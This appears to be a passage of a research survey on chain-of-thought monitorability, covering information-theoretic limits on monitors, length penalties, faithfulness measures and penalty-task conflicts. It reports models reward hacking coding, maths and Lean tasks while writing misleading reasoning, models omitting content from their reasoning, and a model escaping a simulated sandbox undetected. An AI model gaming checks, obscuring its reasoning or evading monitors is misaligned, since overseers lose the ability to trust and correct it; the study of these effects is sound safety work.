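I(Z;Y|X) is how much the reasoning tells someone about the correct answer if they already have the prompt. In training, a reward of 1 for a correct answer takes its place. For I(X;Z), they substitute the total surprisal of the reasoning, which gives

reward = correct − β · Σ −ln Q(token | earlier reasoning)

Q is the probability that a frozen language model gives each token, given the earlier reasoning but not the prompt. It plays the same role as the prior in a VIB. A token with a probability of 0.9 under Q adds 0.11 nats to the penalty, and one with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9. If Q were instead a uniform prior over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token would add 11.5 nats, and the bottleneck would become an ordinary length penalty.

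Massoli and colleagues tested the reward on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. With light compression, average accuracy in mathematics rose for all four groups of models while their reasoning got shorter. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, accuracy rose by 1.5 points and length fell by about 24%. A version trained with a target length lost 13.8 points on one competition test, but it compressed its reasoning heavily, so this doesn't compare the two methods at equal length.

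A surprisal penalty could make a model's reasoning easier or harder to oversee. Odd shorthand is penalized more than fluent sentences, so the model has less incentive to abbreviate its reasoning into something a person can't follow. But an admission such as "the tests check only two cases, so I'll store those answers" is also surprising text, so the objective discourages it unless writing it makes a correct answer more likely. A bottleneck on activations similarly discourages keeping information about a safety property unrelated to its target. The main results were accuracy and length, which don't show which effect is larger.

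### How much a monitor can gain from the reasoning

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, calculated a limit on how useful reasoning can be to a monitor. Let O be the model's output and A the attribute that the monitor is looking for, such as whether a program cheats its tests. They assume that A depends only on the output and possibly the prompt. They then compare an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt with one that also reads the reasoning. The gain in accuracy, δ, satisfies

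0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(A;Z|X))

with the information in nats. If the reasoning carries 0.02 nats about the attribute beyond what the prompt reveals, the limit is √0.04 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

This limit is loose. For an attribute that is present half the time, about 0.02 nats can raise a monitor's accuracy from 50% to 60%. Above 0.5 nats, the limit exceeds 100 percentage points and so doesn't constrain the gain. The gain also looks small when the behaviour is rare. If one program in 100 cheats, reasoning that exposes every cheat can raise accuracy by at most one percentage point.

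It isn't enough for the reasoning to be informative about the output in general. Anwar and colleagues split that information into two parts:

I(O;Z|X) = I(A;Z|X) + I(O;Z|A,X)

Suppose a model writes a program that uses either a loop or recursion and is either honest or cheats, with all four combinations equally likely. Reasoning that reveals only whether the program uses a loop or recursion carries 1 bit of information about the program and none about whether it cheats. A model may therefore need its written reasoning to do a task even if that reasoning doesn't help a particular monitor.

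Real monitors fall short of the ideal for two reasons, which Anwar and colleagues measure separately. The information gap is the monitor's error in predicting the output from the reasoning. For example, a monitor might fail to predict the final program from a terse note. The elicitation error is its error in judging the attribute given the output. A monitor might correctly predict a program full of stored answers but not classify this as cheating. Together, these errors lower accuracy by at most √(2 · (information gap + elicitation error)), so errors of 0.01 nats each could lower it by up to 20 percentage points.

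If the monitor is a copy of the model it monitors, there is no information gap, because the copy predicts the output exactly as the model does. The copy may still judge the output badly, which is elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, because these models have limited ability to hide meaning in their reasoning.

Shortening a model's written reasoning could make it harder to monitor in two ways. The model could stop writing down a relevant fact, in which case I(A;Z|X) falls and no monitor can recover the fact from the text. It could also keep the fact but write it in compressed notation, which increases the information gap, though a monitor trained on examples of that notation may be able to close it.

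### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar and colleagues also tried the opposite of compression, rewarding the model for increasing I(O;Z|X), the information that its reasoning and output share. Like the conditional bottleneck, this objective encourages informative reasoning, but it rewards information about the model's own output, whether or not it is correct, and does not penalize I(X;Z).

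To estimate the information, the method samples 16 reasoning texts for the same prompt. It compares the probability of an output given its own reasoning with the output's average probability over all 16. If these are 0.8 and 0.2, the estimate is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 nats. If the output is equally likely whichever reasoning precedes it, the estimate is zero. The method divides the estimate by the length of the output, then scales and caps the result before adding it to the other rewards. It needs no labels for the attribute.

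The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on three tasks, each with a built-in way to cheat. In a coding task, programs could pass two visible tests without solving the general problem. In a mathematics task, the checker accepted the correct answer or any negative number. In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into the language of the proof checker Lean, and it could earn full reward with a trivial statement that compiled.

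When the models were trained on the task reward alone, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply on the mathematics and Lean tasks. The models wrote what looked like genuine reasoning and then gave an answer that exploited the flaw, although nothing in training rewarded them for fooling a monitor. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor made this worse on all three tasks. When Anwar and colleagues also added the reward for shared information, the monitor's accuracy stayed high. The coding model unlearned its cheating, the mathematics model never started cheating, and the Lean model still cheated, but much less often.

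A judge model also scored the final reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage, meaning how completely it accounts for the answer:

| Rewards used in training | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and satisfying the monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, satisfying the monitor and shared information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

In the mathematics column, rewarding the model for satisfying the monitor raised coverage from 2.13 to 3.27 while the monitor became less accurate. Reasoning can therefore score well on measures of this kind and still mislead.

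The obvious way to exploit the new reward is to copy the answer into the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues tested this by training a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on difficult science questions and telling it how the grading worked. The share of reasoning texts that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1% with one description of the grader and to 26.0% with a more explicit one. A judge classed only about 1% of the texts as deliberate exploitation, and Anwar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in the average information estimate. However, the estimate rose by about a quarter with the first description, so the reward probably isn't immune to copying. A monitor can use a copied answer to learn the output in advance, but not to learn how the model reached it.

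### Conflicting results on shorter reasoning

Direct tests of length penalties have produced conflicting results. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) penalised the number of words and found no consistent effect on monitorability, according to Lewis-Lim and colleagues. Their models learned to evade the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, probably because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a simple word counter registers very few.

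Arora and Zanette reported that their penalty made reasoning less faithful. They used a common test that adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, for example that a Stanford professor favours one of the options. If the model uses the hint, faithful reasoning should disclose it. To check for this, they searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor".

A 2026 experiment on Qwen3-4B and two other small models used the same reward formula and found the reverse. Faithfulness rose roughly in line with how much the training had shortened the models' reasoning on mathematics problems. The researchers measured faithfulness only on questions where the hint made a model change its answer, using a judge model to decide whether the reasoning gave the hint as a reason for the answer.

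Much of the conflict comes from how faithfulness is defined. The researchers applied both tests to Arora and Zanette's own models. The keyword search largely reproduced the original results, but by the judge's ratings, faithfulness rose with the penalty. Suppose 100 answers switch to the hinted option. Before training, 60 of the reasoning texts mention the hint and 30 give it as a reason. After training, 45 mention it and 40 give it as a reason. The keyword search would show faithfulness falling, and the judge's ratings would show it rising. The keyword search also counts a text such as "the professor thinks it's B, but I should work this out myself" as faithful, although it is misleading if the model chose B because of the professor.

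It is unclear why admissions became more common. Short texts were more likely to contain them even before training, but about 59% of the increase remained after the researchers accounted for the change in length. When asked afterwards whether the hint had mattered, the models trained to write shorter reasoning were also more likely to admit that it had, even when they were reading reasoning written by the original model.

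Lewis-Lim and colleagues make the broadest comparison, testing three models at five length settings each. They measure monitorability by whether a monitor can tell when some influence has changed the answer, using a score that also counts false alarms. For reasoning about a user's known opinions, no model with shortened reasoning scored more than 0.08 below its original on a 0-to-1 scale, even with up to 70% less text. In one short piece of reasoning, the model still noted that a user named Greg was left-leaning and related its answer to this.

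The results were worse for medical questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. In most settings the score fell by 0.1 or less, but training with a target of 512 tokens lowered it by more than 0.2 for every model. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. For Qwen3-8B, the share of texts that left out the cue rose from 6% to 40%. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as confirmation of its own clinical argument. A keyword search would have counted this as disclosure.

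They measure faithfulness by how much a model's reasoning helps an observer predict its answers. The observer sees the model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a related one, with and without seeing the reasoning. If the reasoning raises the observer's accuracy from 60% to 72%, the score is 30%, because accuracy rose by 12 of a possible 40 points. This score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, mainly because the models had become less consistent. If a model gives its most common answer to a question only 60% of the time, no explanation lets an observer predict its answer correctly more than 60% of the time.

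The clearest example is Olmo3-7B on diabetes records. The original model said yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for almost everyone else, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a target of 1,000 tokens, its explanations were not much worse and still emphasised glucose, but its answers followed the patient's glucose level much less reliably. The model's consistency fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and its faithfulness score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

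This is hard to attribute to length alone, because all 15 settings combine length pressure with further training on mathematics. Comparing the trained models with the originals therefore can't separate the two effects. In some settings, the reasoning also became 40% to 65% shorter with no loss of faithfulness.

The four measures therefore answer different questions:

| Measure | What it tests | Result after length training | What it can miss |
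|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | whether the hint appears in the reasoning | fell | a mention that denies the hint's influence |
| Stated dependence | whether the reasoning gives the hint as a reason | rose | false admissions on other questions |
| Detection | whether a monitor can tell which answers an influence changed | mostly held, but fell with a very short target | influences that nobody tested |
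| Prediction | whether the reasoning helps to predict related answers | mostly fell | whether the text is misleading or the model is inconsistent, unless the evaluator also measures consistency |

Differences in measurement don't fully explain the conflicting results. Stated dependence rose in the Qwen3-4B experiment, which cut the model's text to as little as 15% of its original length, whereas models trained towards 512 tokens became less likely to present a medical cue as their reason. The type of penalty may have contributed, since a group penalty lets the model write more when a problem needs it, while a fixed target stays the same for every problem. The questions and cues also differed, however, so this is only a plausible explanation.

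### When a penalty conflicts with the task

Max Kaufmann, David Lindner, Roland Zimmermann and Rohin Shah (2026) proposed a way to predict the effect of a penalty before training. They separate rewards for the output from rewards for the reasoning text. The output reward determines what computation the model has to perform, while the text reward affects only what it writes. The pair can be related in three ways:

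- **In conflict.** No text that scores well can describe the computation the output needs. An example is a reward for passing tests by cheating, combined with a penalty for writing about cheating.
- **Orthogonal.** Some text scores well and also describes the computation. A reward for writing in capital letters is orthogonal, since a model can announce a plan to cheat in capitals.
- **Aligned.** Text that scores well makes the model compute a better answer, as when a reward favours sound reasoning steps.

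They predict that reasoning becomes harder to monitor only when the reward for it conflicts with the task. In their example of a harmful length penalty, a model tracks a coin through a series of flips. If it has too little room to write out each state, it abbreviates so heavily that a reader can't be sure it is reasoning about coins. Suppose there are 20 flips and a clear record of each takes at least four tokens, or 80 in total. A limit of 200 tokens is then orthogonal to the task, while a limit of 40 conflicts with it. Their predictions were correct in experiments on coin flips and on code with hidden flaws. The models also found conflicting rewards harder to satisfy, which may explain why some earlier attempts to provoke obscure reasoning failed.

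This accounts for some of the disagreement between studies. Disclosing a hint takes one sentence, so a moderate length penalty leaves plenty of room for it, and monitors could still detect deference to a user's opinions in very short texts. Reasoning in Chinese also fits this explanation, because it can satisfy a word limit while describing the whole computation, and a monitor that reads Chinese can follow it.

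The framework explains the medical results less well. A 512-token target leaves room for a sentence on what colleagues believe, yet the models often left it out or misrepresented its role. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that monitorability fell in line with how much training had shortened the reasoning relative to the original model, not with how many tokens remained. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer texts than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 against 0.83. A length penalty can therefore reduce monitorability even when an honest disclosure would fit, perhaps because training on correct answers gives the model no reason to use tokens on one.

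Anwar and colleagues found a more serious exception, since their models' reasoning became misleading even with no reward on the text. Kaufmann and colleagues focus on tasks where the model has to do the important computation in writing, and returning a negative number doesn't require that. Their test is therefore best for ruling out bad penalties. A developer should expect trouble if no clear text can satisfy the penalty, but a penalty that passes the test may still be unsafe.

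### Longer reasoning and newer models

*Monitoring Monitorability*, published by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI in December 2025, reported that longer reasoning is generally more monitorable. This doesn't imply that training for brevity must make reasoning less monitorable, because such training changes the model's weights, and therefore what it tends to include, while letting a model think for longer does not change the weights. A model trained for brevity may drop repeated checks and keep every disclosure, or do the reverse. The experiments on length penalties test this directly, and they found that the penalties harmed monitorability in some cases but not in others.

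Longer texts may be more revealing partly because models have less control over them. OpenAI found that models are less able to control the properties of their reasoning text when asked to reason for longer. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), says that recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The models in AISI's tests were explicitly instructed to omit content, so the results don't show how often they do so without being told to.

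In the same tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A drop in accuracy has been a useful sign that a length penalty is removing steps the model needs. If the model can do those steps internally, its accuracy will hold up while the steps disappear from its written reasoning. This ability also narrows the range of tasks for which Kaufmann and colleagues' framework can make predictions.

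OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better text prediction in pre-training and to some changes in architecture. It also reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can give models more control over their reasoning text, and predicts that monitoring will become harder as models grow more capable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) similarly report that in AISI's tests, many properties that monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Neither result is about length penalties, but both mean that evidence from small models in 2025 may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

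Monitoring only a model's actions isn't a dependable substitute for monitoring its reasoning. In its most weakly protected simulated sandbox, AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with the model's safeguards turned off. The monitor could see the model's actions but not its reasoning. The model refused to try to escape in 64% of runs. In the attempts it carried out, it escaped without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

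### Comparing a shortened model with the original

As with other compression objectives, the evaluator needs to test several penalty strengths and a control trained without the penalty. Here the control should be trained on the same problems as the penalized models. The Qwen3-4B experiment included such a control for several of its tests. The evaluator should report the length of the reasoning as a fraction of the original model's, since relative compression predicted the loss of monitorability better than the number of tokens did.

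Hints suit such tests because the evaluator knows what changed the model's answer. It is worth recording separately whether the reasoning mentions the hint, whether it gives the hint as a reason for the answer, and how often a monitor raises a false alarm. Asking each question about ten times shows whether the model's answers have become less consistent. If they have, monitoring the text better won't restore an observer's ability to predict what the model will do.

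Some shortcuts appear only in the output. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, a model had to move one function out of a Python class and return the complete code. After length training, it often moved the function correctly but then stopped, leaving out later parts of the class that it should have copied unchanged. A judge that read the reasoning couldn't detect this, because the model never wrote down the decision to stop. The reasoning did show the shortcut on a spelling task, where the original model checked every word and was right 94% of the time. After length training, the model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its errors it had checked whole paragraphs at once. Asking it to work step by step made it check each word again.
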